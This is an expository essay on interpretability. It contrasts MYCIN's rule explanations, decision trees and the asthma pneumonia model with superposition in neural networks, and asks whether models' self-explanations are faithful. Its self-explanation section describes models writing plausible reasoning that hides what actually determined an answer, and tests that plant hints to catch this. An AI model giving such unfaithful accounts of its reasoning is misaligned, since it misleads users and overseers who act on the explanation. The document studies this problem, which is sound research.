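# From explicit rules to learned representations: what can no longer be read, and whether a model's own explanations fill the gap

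## Hand-written rules, learned networks and explanations in words

Engineers can build a program that sorts, diagnoses or decides by writing out its rules, or by training a neural network (a large system of adjustable numbers) on examples until it gives the right answers. Anyone who can read the written rules can find the line behind a decision and change it, but a trained network has no such lines. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that people specify how these models learn but not what they learn.

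Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are trained networks that produce language, so a user can ask one why it gave a certain answer. The reply will be fluent, but the user cannot tell from the text alone whether it describes what happened inside the network.

### Rules and decision trees

A rule pairs a condition with a conclusion. MYCIN, an early medical program, had a rule that if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus, then it is *Neisseria*, with a certainty of 0.8. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program could answer a user's "why" by printing such rules in English.

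A decision tree puts conditions in order. Each branching point holds one question about the case, and each answer leads either to another question or to a decision. Take a small screening task: flag a case for review if exactly one of two tests, A and B, is positive. (A clinic might want this because the tests ought to agree.) Written as a tree, the whole program is:

```
if A is positive:
    if B is positive:   do not flag
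    otherwise:          flag
otherwise:
    if B is positive:   flag
    otherwise:          do not flag
```

The program has four paths, and a person can read each one without reading the others. The path a case took is a full account of how the program decided it.

### The same decision in a network

A neural network is built from units. A unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024, *Speech and Language Processing*). The result is the unit's activation. A common function is max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum z unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Units are arranged in layers, and those between the input and the output are called hidden units. In practice, a training algorithm rather than a person sets the weights. It repeatedly compares the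 network's outputs with the right answers and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error.

A single unit that outputs "flag" whenever its weighted sum is above zero cannot do the two-test task, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Each input is 1 for a positive test and 0 for a negative one, the weights are u and v, and the bias is c. The unit must not flag a case with two negative tests, so c ≤ 0. It must flag the two mixed cases, so u + c > 0 and v + c > 0, which add up to u + v + 2c > 0. Since c ≤ 0, u + v + c is also above zero, and the unit wrongly flags the case with two positive tests. If the four cases are drawn as the corners of a square, the two that should be flagged are diagonally opposite, and no straight line separates them from the other two.

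Adding a hidden layer solves the problem. The network that Jurafsky and Martin give, following an earlier textbook, has two hidden units, where a and b are the results of the two tests:

h1 = max(0, a + b)

h2 = max(0, a + b − 1)

output = h1 − 2 × h2

| Test A | Test B | Tree | h1 | h2 | Network output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | do not flag | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | flag | 1 | 0 | 1 |
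| 1 | 1 | do not flag | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The network agrees with the tree in every case, but neither hidden unit represents "exactly one". The unit h1 counts the positive tests, so its activation is highest when both are positive, a case the network does not flag. The unit h2 is active only when both tests are positive. In the hidden layer, "exactly one" exists only as a combination, with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0. It becomes a single number only at the output, which is the network's answer. The two flagged cases have identical hidden values, and Jurafsky and Martin say this merger makes the task easy for the output unit. It also means that a reader cannot tell from the hidden values or the output whether only A or only B was positive, whereas the tree has a separate line for each case.

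This network is small enough that "count the positive tests, then take off two if both are positive" is a fair description of it. But Jurafsky and Martin chose its weights by hand as a teaching example, and a trained network may not be as easy to describe. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) describes an exhaustive search of a small network trained on the same function. The researchers found 85 different circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute the function perfectly on their own, and an average of 535.8 consistent ways to read each circuit as a combination of logic gates. This is an undercount, because the search left out readings that assign one gate to several units. Many of the readings may differ only in unimportant ways, and a stricter test might rule some out. Still, the researchers had every number in the network and did not arrive at a single account of how it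 works.

### A place, a name and a separate switch

*Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) gave the standard terms for this change. In a local representation, each computing element stands for one thing, while in a distributed representation, each thing is a pattern of activity over many elements and each element helps represent many things. The two hidden units above form a small distributed representation, since "exactly one" is a pattern across the two units and h1 is active for "exactly one" and for "both".

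Each distinction in the tree is made at a specific branching point, so a reader can find where "only B positive" is separated from "both positive". In a distributed memory, Hinton and colleagues note, every connection helps to store many patterns, so nobody can point to the place that holds a particular item.

Distinctions in a tree also have names, because somebody had to write "B is positive" to build it. A pattern over a thousand units has no name to begin with, and Hinton and colleagues grant that naming a pattern is harder than naming a single unit. A suitable word may not even exist. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and add that a network's concepts need not match any category people have named.

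The loss of a separate switch is easiest to see by trying to edit the example. Suppose test B turns out to give false alarms, and the clinic no longer wants to flag cases in which B alone is positive. In the tree, someone changes the second "flag" to "do not flag", and the other three paths stay as they were. In the network, both kinds of flagged case reach the output unit with the same hidden values, so no change to the output weights can treat them differently. The edit has to go further back. Setting the weight from B to h1 to zero does remove the unwanted flag, but it also moves the output for two positive tests from 0 to −1, and the weight on h2 then has to go from −2 to −1 to repair that. (If the outputs are to stay at exactly 0 and 1, no change to a single number will do.)

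Hinton and colleagues saw the same entanglement as an advantage. In their example, a network learns that chimpanzees like onions. If its patterns for chimpanzees and gorillas overlap, the changed connections automatically make it more likely to predict that gorillas like onions too, which is usually a sensible guess. In a network with one unit per animal, the new fact would stay with the chimpanzee unit, and generalizing it would require an additional mechanism. The overlap that makes a single fact hard to edit in isolation therefore also lets the network handle new cases.

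Distributed codes also use units efficiently. Hinton and colleagues considered units that each respond to a broad zone of possible inputs, with overlapping zones. For n units with zones of radius r in a k-dimensional space, they found that accuracy is proportional to n × r^(k−1). In six dimensions, doubling the radius makes the code 2^5 = 32 times as accurate with the same number of units, provided that it only has to represent a few things at once. But each unit then responds to a wider range of inputs, so a person reading one unit at a time learns less from it.

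Anyone who has the weights can print every activation for any input, so the hidden units in the table can be inspected just like the lines of the tree. But by default, a network comes with no record of which numbers belong to which distinction, what to call that distinction, or how to change it alone. Researchers can try to work this out afterwards by looking for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, usually as directions in the space of its activations. Single units are often a poor starting point because many of them respond to several concepts that look unrelated to a person. This is partly due to superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

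However, writing a network by hand does not guarantee understanding it. Hinton and colleagues warned that someone who has set every connection may feel sure of how the network behaves, but that this feeling is often an illusion when the behavior depends on the whole pattern of interacting influences.

### Explanations that a model writes

A language model is a network that assigns probabilities to sequences of words and predicts what comes next. It writes by predicting a piece of text, adding it to the input, and predicting again. The same process can produce both an answer and an account of how or why the model reached it. Such an account is a self-explanation, whether the model writes it before or after the answer.

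A chain of thought is the text of intermediate steps that a model writes before its final answer, and a reasoning model is a model trained to write a long chain of thought first. Text written after an answer cannot have helped produce it, but a chain of thought can, because the model takes its own earlier words as input. Even so, the model may write ten lines of steps and then give an answer that something else in the prompt had already determined.

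Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, and most later work on explanations relies on this distinction. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects how the model actually reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, worse than an obviously poor one, because the judge will act on it.

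Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, used a more everyday comparison in April 2025. Before an exam, someone slips a student a note with an answer on it. The student copies the answer, then writes out plausible reasoning that doesn't mention the note. The reasoning may be sound, and a grader might well give it full marks, but it is a false account of why the student chose that answer. Experimenters have built a family of tests on this idea, in which they plant hints in a model's prompt and check whether its explanation mentions them.

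An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Completeness is the degree to which an explanation mentions every factor that mattered. Suppose test A is positive, test B is negative, and the program's stated reason for the flag is that test A was positive. This reason is faithful, because the flag would disappear if A were negative. But B's negative result mattered just as much, so a reader who had only this explanation would wrongly expect a flag when both tests are positive.

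Jacovi and Goldberg do not use completeness as a term of their own, and the closest concepts in their survey are two measures for explanations that rank parts of the input by importance. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when an experimenter deletes the top-ranked parts, and sufficiency is how closely those parts alone reproduce the original output. The incomplete explanation above would pass on both measures if deleting a test result means setting it to 0. Deleting A removes the flag, and keeping only A preserves it because B was already 0. The explanation passes because such measures assume that inputs contribute independently to the output. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it, and it fails in the two-test task, where a positive A counts for or against a flag depending on B.

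### Why faithfulness is hard to measure

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot show which ones are accurate. If people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so their ratings can only measure plausibility. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a later survey, uses the same two terms, faithfulness and plausibility, for language models, and adds that there is no correct version to compare a free-text explanation with.

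Testing whether explanations help people at their work also fails to show whether the explanations are true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that marks the supposedly important words in a text. When the system's answer is right, it marks random content words, and when the answer is wrong, it marks random punctuation. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking markings and would make better decisions, even though every explanation they saw was false.

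Another approach builds a simple, readable model and measures its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the network. In the two-test example, the tree has perfect fidelity because it matches the network in all four cases, but it describes the steps wrongly, since nothing in the network tests A and then B. Jacovi and Goldberg found that tests of this kind assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The tree and the network are a counter-example to that assumption. High fidelity may be enough for predicting a network's output, but it does not establish how the network works.

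Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation is an approximation, so it loses information, and there will always be some input on which it departs from the model. They proposed asking how faithful an explanation is, for which models and tasks, and over which inputs. A model might explain its verdicts on film reviews well but its answers to general questions badly. They wanted the same tests for models that are supposed to be readable by design, because researchers had treated attention, one network component, as a built-in explanation until others cast doubt on it.

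*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, argues that a model's explanations of its own predictions are unlikely to involve genuine introspection, because the model generates them by the same process as the predictions, without access to information about that process. The paper also points out that asking for an explanation can change the answer it was meant to explain. The argument about access is a reason for suspicion but not quite a proof. In the transformer, the type of network behind current assistants, attention modules carry information from earlier positions in a text to later ones, so some trace of the computation behind an answer could reach the words that explain it. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does, and whether it shapes what the model writes.

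Two questions need evidence. The first is how much harder a system becomes to inspect when a learned network replaces written rules, given that a large set of rules may be less readable than four lines about two tests, and that researchers have tools for searching a network's numbers. The second is whether a model's explanation of itself makes up for any of that loss by showing readers which factors decided the answer and what would have changed it.

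## Records of rule-based systems in medicine and chess

A reader can follow a screening program with four paths without help. MYCIN, which Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, had rules numbered past 500, so its designers had to decide how a physician could find the few that mattered for a particular patient.

### How MYCIN used its rules and reported them

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal to the facts needed to reach it, a procedure called backward chaining. To identify an organism, it collected every rule whose conclusion concerned identity and checked each rule's conditions. If a condition depended on an unknown fact, finding it became a new goal, with its own set of rules. If no rule could supply the fact, the program prompted the physician for it.

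As it ran, MYCIN stored each goal, the rules it had tried for that goal, and the reason why any rule had failed. Scott and colleagues call this record the history tree. Part of one looks like this, in simplified form:

```
goal: identity of the organism
    Rule 003 needs the organism's category
        goal: category of the organism
            Rule 037 needs to know if the infection began in hospital
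                goal: hospital-acquired or not   (question 15)
```

In the consultation that this tree comes from, MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. When the physician types WHY, MYCIN prints that the answer will help determine the organism's category, followed by Rule 037, which starts with the conditions already established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the infection also began outside hospital, there is strong evidence (certainty 0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, the family that includes *E. coli*. When the physician types WHY again, MYCIN moves one level up the tree and prints Rule 003, which uses the category to determine the organism's identity.

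The HOW command moves down the tree instead. When the physician asks how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative, it answers that Rule 027 gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic. When the physician asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN has no rule to cite, because the physician supplied that fact in answer to question 11.

After a consultation, a user could also ask why MYCIN had not reached a particular conclusion. When asked why it had ruled out streptococcus, the program cited Rule 033, the only rule that could have identified the organism as streptococcus, and reported that the rule had failed because it required a round organism and this one was rod-shaped.

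These commands grew out of a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team saw that an English version would partly justify the program's questions to a physician, and Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added the history tree and HOW. When the group later surveyed 200 physicians, it found that good explanations were the most important requirement for such a program.

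MYCIN's explanations were faithful by construction because the rule it printed was the same stored rule it was executing. It translated the rule into English using templates for the 60 building blocks from which people wrote the rules. Editing a rule therefore also changed its explanation, and nobody needed an experiment to find out whether the printed rule had contributed to the answer.

This guarantee covered only the rules, not the interpreter, the separate code that determined which rules to try and when. The explanation routines could not read the interpreter. Scott and colleagues describe how programmers instead built their own knowledge of it into each routine. If someone had changed the interpreter without updating the routines, MYCIN could have given false reasons for skipping a rule. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, write that MYCIN's answers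 accurately described a portion of the reasoning, but that a user who wanted the overall scheme had to ask for every rule the program had used.

### What the rules left out

One of MYCIN's rules was that if a patient is under eight years old, the program should not prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline. William Clancey, who joined the project in 1975, recalled in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (Clancey, 1993) that he knew what all the words in the rule meant but could not see why it was correct.

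The reason for the rule is that tetracycline settles in developing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained none of this information. A user who kept typing WHY would see the goal the rule served, and then the goal above that, but never the reason for the rule. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, first published in 1983) calls this missing material the rule's justification. Someone who has it knows when to break the rule. If an infection might kill a child and tetracycline would cure it, saving the child matters more than preventing discolored teeth. Neither MYCIN nor a student who had only read its rules could work that out.

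When Clancey and his colleagues asked physicians to justify rules they believed and followed, the physicians very often could not, or answered so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they had consciously taken.

Clancey's other criticism concerned the order of the conditions within a rule. Rule 535 applies if the infection is meningitis, the evidence is only circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. Logically the order makes no difference, since all five conditions must hold. But MYCIN checked them from first to last, asking questions as needed, so putting age before alcoholism kept it from asking whether a young child was an alcoholic. Putting meningitis before "bacterial" made the program settle the general diagnosis before the specific one, a sensible diagnostic strategy. The rule writers had chosen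 these orders deliberately, but their reasons appeared nowhere in the program.

When several rules bore on the same goal, MYCIN tried them in numerical order, which reflected only when each rule had been entered and had no medical meaning. The order of its questions sometimes followed a medical strategy and sometimes only the rule numbers, and a physician could not tell which from the printed rules.

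Even the names in the rules could mislead readers when their meanings shifted. Clancey found that rule authors had stretched the term "significance" as they added rules, until it covered both evidence of an infection and a culture free of contamination. This did not make MYCIN's advice worse, because the program only matched symbols, but it made the rules harder for people to understand and change.

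These problems surfaced when Clancey tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules with a program called GUIDON. He and Reed Letsinger then rebuilt the rule base as NEOMYCIN, which stored the strategy separately from the medical facts. One strategic rule, which mentions no disease, is to pursue the unusual causes of a hypothesis if it has any. For bacterial meningitis, the program looks up the label "unusual causes" in its classification of diseases and finds, among others, the bacterium listeria. The builders could now mark the order of the strategic rules as deliberate. They needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to work out what each condition was for.

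Clancey describes a separate demonstration program for the missing justifications. It restated MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis as steps in the course of an infection, in which a microbe enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. The rule about alcoholism, for example, became a statement that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and weakens the patient's defenses. A reader still had to know how the body normally works to fill in the other steps.

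Writing the strategy down also made explanation harder in one respect. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that translating NEOMYCIN's rules into English no longer produced useful explanations, because a general rule such as "pursue unusual causes" means little to a physician until somebody connects it to a particular patient. Justification also has no natural stopping point, since the account of tetracycline could continue into the chemistry of how the drug binds to bone. Clancey concluded that how far to go depends on what the listener already knows and needs.

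### The rule that asthma lowers the risk of death

Clancey could at least question the people who wrote MYCIN's rules. In the 1990s, the Cost-Effective HealthCare project instead used computers to derive models from hospital records. It aimed to find pneumonia patients whose risk of dying was low enough for doctors to treat them safely at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used records of 14,199 pneumonia patients from 78 hospitals in 23 American states. Clinical experts chose 46 variables for each patient, including age, asthma and blood test results. The researchers built eight kinds of model from 9,847 of the cases and tested them on the other 4,352. The models included a neural network, a set of learned rules and a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the variables into a probability.

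The neural network's advantage depended on the measure and the data. Cooper and colleagues used each model to select the patients with the highest predicted chance of survival, then counted how many of them had died. When each model selected about 30% of patients, the share who had died was below 1.5% for every model, and no two models differed by more than 1% across the range the researchers examined. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues report the AUC, which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than one who survived. By this measure, the network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same records and by 0.86 to 0.77 on a second pneumonia dataset.

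On one of the two datasets, the rule-learning method produced a rule that patients with asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The rule described the records correctly, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where effective treatment lowered their death rate below that of the general population. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner.

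Suppose, for example, that 20 in 100 patients with asthma would die if treated at home, 5 in 100 die after intensive care, and 11 in 100 of all hospital patients die. The records contain the 5 and the 11 but not the 20, because the patients with asthma went to hospital. A model trained on those records will correctly rank asthma as a sign of low risk in them, but a doctor who uses the model to decide whom to send home will endanger patients with asthma. Testing the model on more records of the same kind won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same pattern.

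The team decided against using the neural network on patients. Caruana and colleagues stress that the asthma problem by itself was fixable, for example by removing asthma from the inputs or retraining the network without the asthma patients. (Removing asthma might not have been enough, since wheezing and chronic lung disease were also inputs and a network could have learned part of the pattern from them.) The team worried about similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received especially aggressive care, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, and the team had no practical way to check. They chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but as a single negative weight that a person could find and change.

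Caruana and colleagues inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern; as far as these accounts show, nobody found it by looking inside them. The team reasoned that if the rule-learning method had picked up the pattern from the data, the networks "certainly" had too. In his slides two years later, Caruana wrote "probably". The inference is reasonable, since the pattern was strong enough for several simpler methods to find. But it means that the team's best evidence about its most accurate model came from reading a different one.

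Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 records with a more flexible readable model. Its prediction is a sum:

score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + ... + f(age, cancer) + ...

Each f is a function learned from the data. There is one for each of the 46 variables and each of 10 pairs, so a person can inspect the whole model as 56 graphs. The score is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so one extra point multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The pairs are needed because some effects are not additive. A function of two tests can express "exactly one of the two is positive", but a sum of single-variable functions cannot, for the same reason that a single unit could not.

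This model reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression, and roughly matched the old network's reported performance. It had learned that asthma lowers risk, and its graphs showed the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. "Intelligible Models for HealthCare" suggests that these patients may also have received earlier or more aggressive care. An expert could delete or redraw any of the three terms without changing the rest of the model.

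The graphs also revealed a quirk in how the data recorded heart rate. The curve had an odd shape, and the researchers found that the records contained no values between 40 and 120, because the database stored both normal and missing heart rates as 0.

The original team also had readable models but had not recognized the problem with lung disease or chest pain. Perhaps those models did not contain the patterns, or perhaps readers passed over them because they looked less absurd than the one about asthma. As with the tetracycline rule, readers could see an association in the new model's graphs but needed outside knowledge to explain it. For example, the risk curve jumps at age 86, and Caruana and colleagues could only guess whether doctors treat the very old differently or the jump is an artifact.

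Whether a pattern needs repair also depends on the model's purpose. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, which wants to predict what will happen to patients under the care they actually receive.

### Correct chess trees that experts could not follow

In the pneumonia study, a doctor could understand the learned rule at a glance. Work on chess endgames in the late 1970s and 1980s showed that a machine can also produce explicit rules that experts cannot understand.

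Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence, posed a problem about the chess endgame of king and rook against king and knight. A program had to decide from features of the position alone whether the side with the knight would lose within a fixed number of moves. Ross Quinlan wrote ID3, a program that learned decision trees for such tasks from examples. *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986) describes a chess problem with 1.4 million positions and 49 yes-or-no features. Many positions shared the same feature values, which left 715 distinct descriptions, and a tree of about 150 nodes classified them all correctly.

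Each node in such a tree is as explicit as a hand-written rule. But Quinlan reported that experts who saw trees of this kind for their own field often recognized little in them. The way ID3 picks its questions helps to explain this. At each branching point, it takes the feature that most reduces uncertainty about the answer. If a share p of the examples belongs to one class, the uncertainty is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

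which is highest, at 1, when the classes are evenly split. Whether a chess player would ever think of asking that question plays no part in the choice.

The two-test task shows how badly this can fail. Half of the four cases should be flagged, so the uncertainty is 1. Splitting on either test A or test B leaves one flagged case out of two on each side, so the uncertainty is still 1. If the program is also given an irrelevant third test, C, and sees all eight combinations, C is no worse than A or B by this measure. The program may therefore put C at the top and build the full tree for A and B twice, once under each result of C. The resulting tree has eight paths and is right in every case, but a reader would naturally assume that C matters.

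In 1982, Alen Shapiro and Tim Niblett tried a remedy for opaque decision trees on chess endings with king and pawn against king, and Shapiro developed it further under the name structured induction. An expert first divides the problem into smaller ones that are meaningful in chess. The program then learns a small tree for each, and each tree's answer becomes a single feature for the tree above it. Quinlan reported that in one problem, this turned a large and completely opaque tree into a hierarchy of nine small ones, each of which made sense to an expert. The computer still worked out the details, but a person divided the problem into parts, as Clancey's team had done when it reorganized MYCIN.

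### How far single cases go

One case is enough to refute a general claim. The chess trees show that people can read every line of a program and still not understand it, and the asthma rule shows that a model can predict held-out records well and still be unsafe to act on. MYCIN shows that a program can explain its own steps faithfully, at least if it runs on the same rules that it prints.

None of these cases shows how often people catch harmful rules by reading them. People retell the asthma story because someone caught the error, and there is no comparable record of harmful rules that readers looked at and missed. Most of the accounts also come from people who built the systems or worked on the projects, and the chess reports do not include a controlled test of how well experts understood either kind of tree. Researchers had to run experiments to measure how much accuracy is lost by making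 a system readable and how much readability helps a typical reader.

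## Why a learned representation is harder to read: mathematical results

The accounts of MYCIN and the pneumonia models concern particular programs. Mathematical results apply to every system that meets their assumptions, so they can support general claims about trees and networks. Someone still has to check whether a real model meets those assumptions.

### Why networks share units

If every concept has its own unit, a network that learns a new concept needs a free unit with the right connections. Hinton and colleagues imagined a million units, each with random connections to ten thousand others, and a new concept that depends on six particular units. The chance that any of the million units connects to all six is about one in a million. A network that stores concepts as patterns doesn't need a free unit, because training can create a new pattern by slightly changing many existing connections.

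A unit reserved for one rare thing also carries little information, since it is nearly always off. The formula ID3 used for uncertainty gives 1 bit for a yes-or-no unit that is on half the time and about 0.08 bits for one that is on 1% of the time. Units that respond to several things are on more often, so the same number of units can carry more information.

These representations become ambiguous when several things are present at once. Suppose one group of units records a dot's horizontal position and another records its vertical position. Dots at (1, 5) and (3, 2) switch on the same units as dots at (1, 2) and (3, 5), so a reader can't tell from the activity which pair is present. Overlapping zones have a similar weakness, so they work only if features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time.

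### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data to see when they would store more features than they have dimensions. They assumed that features outnumber hidden units, that each feature is usually absent, and that some features matter more than others. Each input x is a list of feature strengths. A strength is 0 with probability S and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a smaller list h and then tries to recover the original:

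h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU is the function max(0, z) from the two-test network. Each column of W is one feature's arrow in the hidden space, and the network adds up the arrows of the features that are present. To recover a feature, it computes how far the total points along that feature's arrow, adds a bias, and replaces any negative result with 0. Training reduces the squared difference between x and x′, with more weight on the important features.

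With five features and two hidden units, what the network stored depended on sparsity, or how often each feature was absent. When features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

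In the pentagon, five features are represented by five arrows of length 1, each 72 degrees from the next. If only feature 1 is present, at full strength, the reading for each feature is the cosine of the angle between its arrow and that of feature 1.

| Feature | Angle from feature 1 | Reading | After a bias of −0.31 and ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |
| 3 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
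| 4 | 144° | −0.81 | 0 |
| 5 | 72° | 0.31 | 0 |

ReLU alone removes the two readings of −0.81, but the negative bias is needed to remove the two false readings of 0.31. The bias also lowers the true reading to 0.69, which the network can correct by using longer arrows. With arrows of length 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 reads 1 and its neighbors read 0. The network still loses faint signals, because any feature with a strength below 0.31 now also reads 0.

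Without ReLU, this arrangement never pays. For a network of that kind, Elhage and colleagues write the loss, up to constants, as

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i and Wᵢ is its arrow. The first sum shrinks as the network stores more features, and the second grows whenever two arrows overlap in either direction. ReLU makes negative overlaps free as long as only one feature is present, and the bias does the same for small positive ones.

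The method fails when features 1 and 3 are both present at full strength. Their arrows add up to a shorter arrow that points exactly along feature 2, so the network of unit arrows outputs 0.31 for feature 2 and 0 for the two features that are present. Neighboring features, such as 1 and 2, don't cause this error. If each feature is independently present 5% of the time, two or more are present together in only about 2% of cases. At 50%, this happens in 81% of cases, and the errors would outweigh the savings.

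Suppose the five features in this network are, in order, French text, chess, insulin, rain and tax, and a person tries to read the network one unit at a time. If the first unit lies along the arrow for French text, its activations for the five features are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The second unit's are 0, 0.95, 0.59, −0.59 and −0.95. An activation of 0.31 on the first unit could come from chess, tax or a weak presence of French text. Both units respond to several features, so neither can be labelled with a single topic, even though each feature has a definite direction.

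The units in this example also have no special status. Rotating the whole pentagon by 10 degrees would change the activations on both units but leave the network equally good. Elhage and colleagues point out that many real layers, unlike this example, apply a function such as ReLU to each unit separately. This makes features somewhat more likely to line up with units, as some do in image networks. But *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that if there are more features than units, the features cannot each have their own unit. Some units therefore have to respond to several features.

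In n dimensions, at most n arrows can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number that can be nearly perpendicular grows exponentially with n. A layer with thousands of units can therefore represent far more features than it has units, with much less overlap between any two than in the two-dimensional pentagon. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, suggests that rare features are natural candidates for overlapping directions, while frequent or safety-critical features may need directions with less overlap.

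Changing how often one feature appears can rearrange the whole layout. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the five features about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution changed from the pentagon to one that dropped the rarer feature and stored the other four as two opposite pairs.

They also wrote that it is "very unclear" which of these results carry over to real networks. They knew the toy model's features because they had created them, but nobody has a list of a language model's features. They did not settle on a definition of a feature, and they admit that their working one, a property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own unit, is slightly circular. According to earlier work described in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training penalties and noise can also produce units with mixed responses, so finding one does not prove that a network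 ran out of dimensions.

### Overlap that helps, and features that are not single directions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues repeated the exercise with more realistic data in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026). They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each passage of a large collection of text and trained a network to compress and recover those lists. Networks with 1,000 or fewer hidden dimensions still stored words in superposition, but some of the overlaps were useful. "December" and "Christmas" tend to occur together, so when "December" is present and raises the reading for "Christmas", the adjustment is usually right.

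In a smaller test with 12 features whose correlations formed a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it used the opposite pairs seen in the earlier toy model, and with 12, it gave each feature its own perpendicular direction. The word networks also placed the months in a circle. They grouped related words into clusters, especially when they had few dimensions or when training penalized large weights. The penalty favors shared structure because it needs smaller weights. Filtering out the noise requires a full-length arrow for each of d features, so the squared lengths add up to about d, while in the ideal case those of the shared solution add up to only m, the number of dimensions.

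The finding that overlap can be useful revises the toy model's account of interference and fits Hinton and colleagues' example of the chimpanzees and gorillas. It also makes a representation harder to read in one way, because a person who treats every overlap as an error will discard something the network relies on. However, Prieto and colleagues showed this in networks that compress lists of words. Language models contain similar circles and clusters, but these may arise for a different reason.

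Reading a position on a circle also takes two directions. If the twelve months lie 30 degrees apart on a circle, an axis through January gives March and November the same value, and a second axis separates them.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes how Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, uses circles to add numbers. When asked for the month six months after August, the model converts August to 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts the result to February. It represents each number as positions on circles for the remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and 100. For 17, these remainders are 1, 2, 7 and 17. The model does the addition separately on each circle. When the researchers changed the positions on the circles, the month in the model's answer changed accordingly. But they had to enlarge the circles to many times their natural size to get this effect, and they call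 their account incomplete.

Researchers can find a shape in a model's representations without knowing what every part of it means. Language models also represent the days of the week as a ring, and Engels and colleagues reported in 2025 that adding a time of day moves a weekday's position towards its neighbors. The space between Wednesday and Thursday might therefore represent late Wednesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) tested this with prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". The model did not appear to use movement around the ring to predict the hour. But a push of the same size along a direction outside the ring's plane made the predicted time 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later, depending on which way the push went.

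The idea that networks store features as overlapping directions has survived in a looser form. Some features need a plane or a more complicated shape, so researchers reading a model have to find the shape as well as the direction. Researchers have built tools for extracting features from real models, but the toy models cannot show how well those tools work.

### The cost of answering questions about a model

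Even with every weight available, some questions about a model take a long time to answer. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, compared types of model by how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about one decision. They considered models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output, and asked for:

- the smallest number of inputs that someone would have to flip to change the output;
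- the smallest set of inputs whose values settle the output, whatever the other inputs are;
- the number of ways to fill in some unknown inputs that produce the output "yes".

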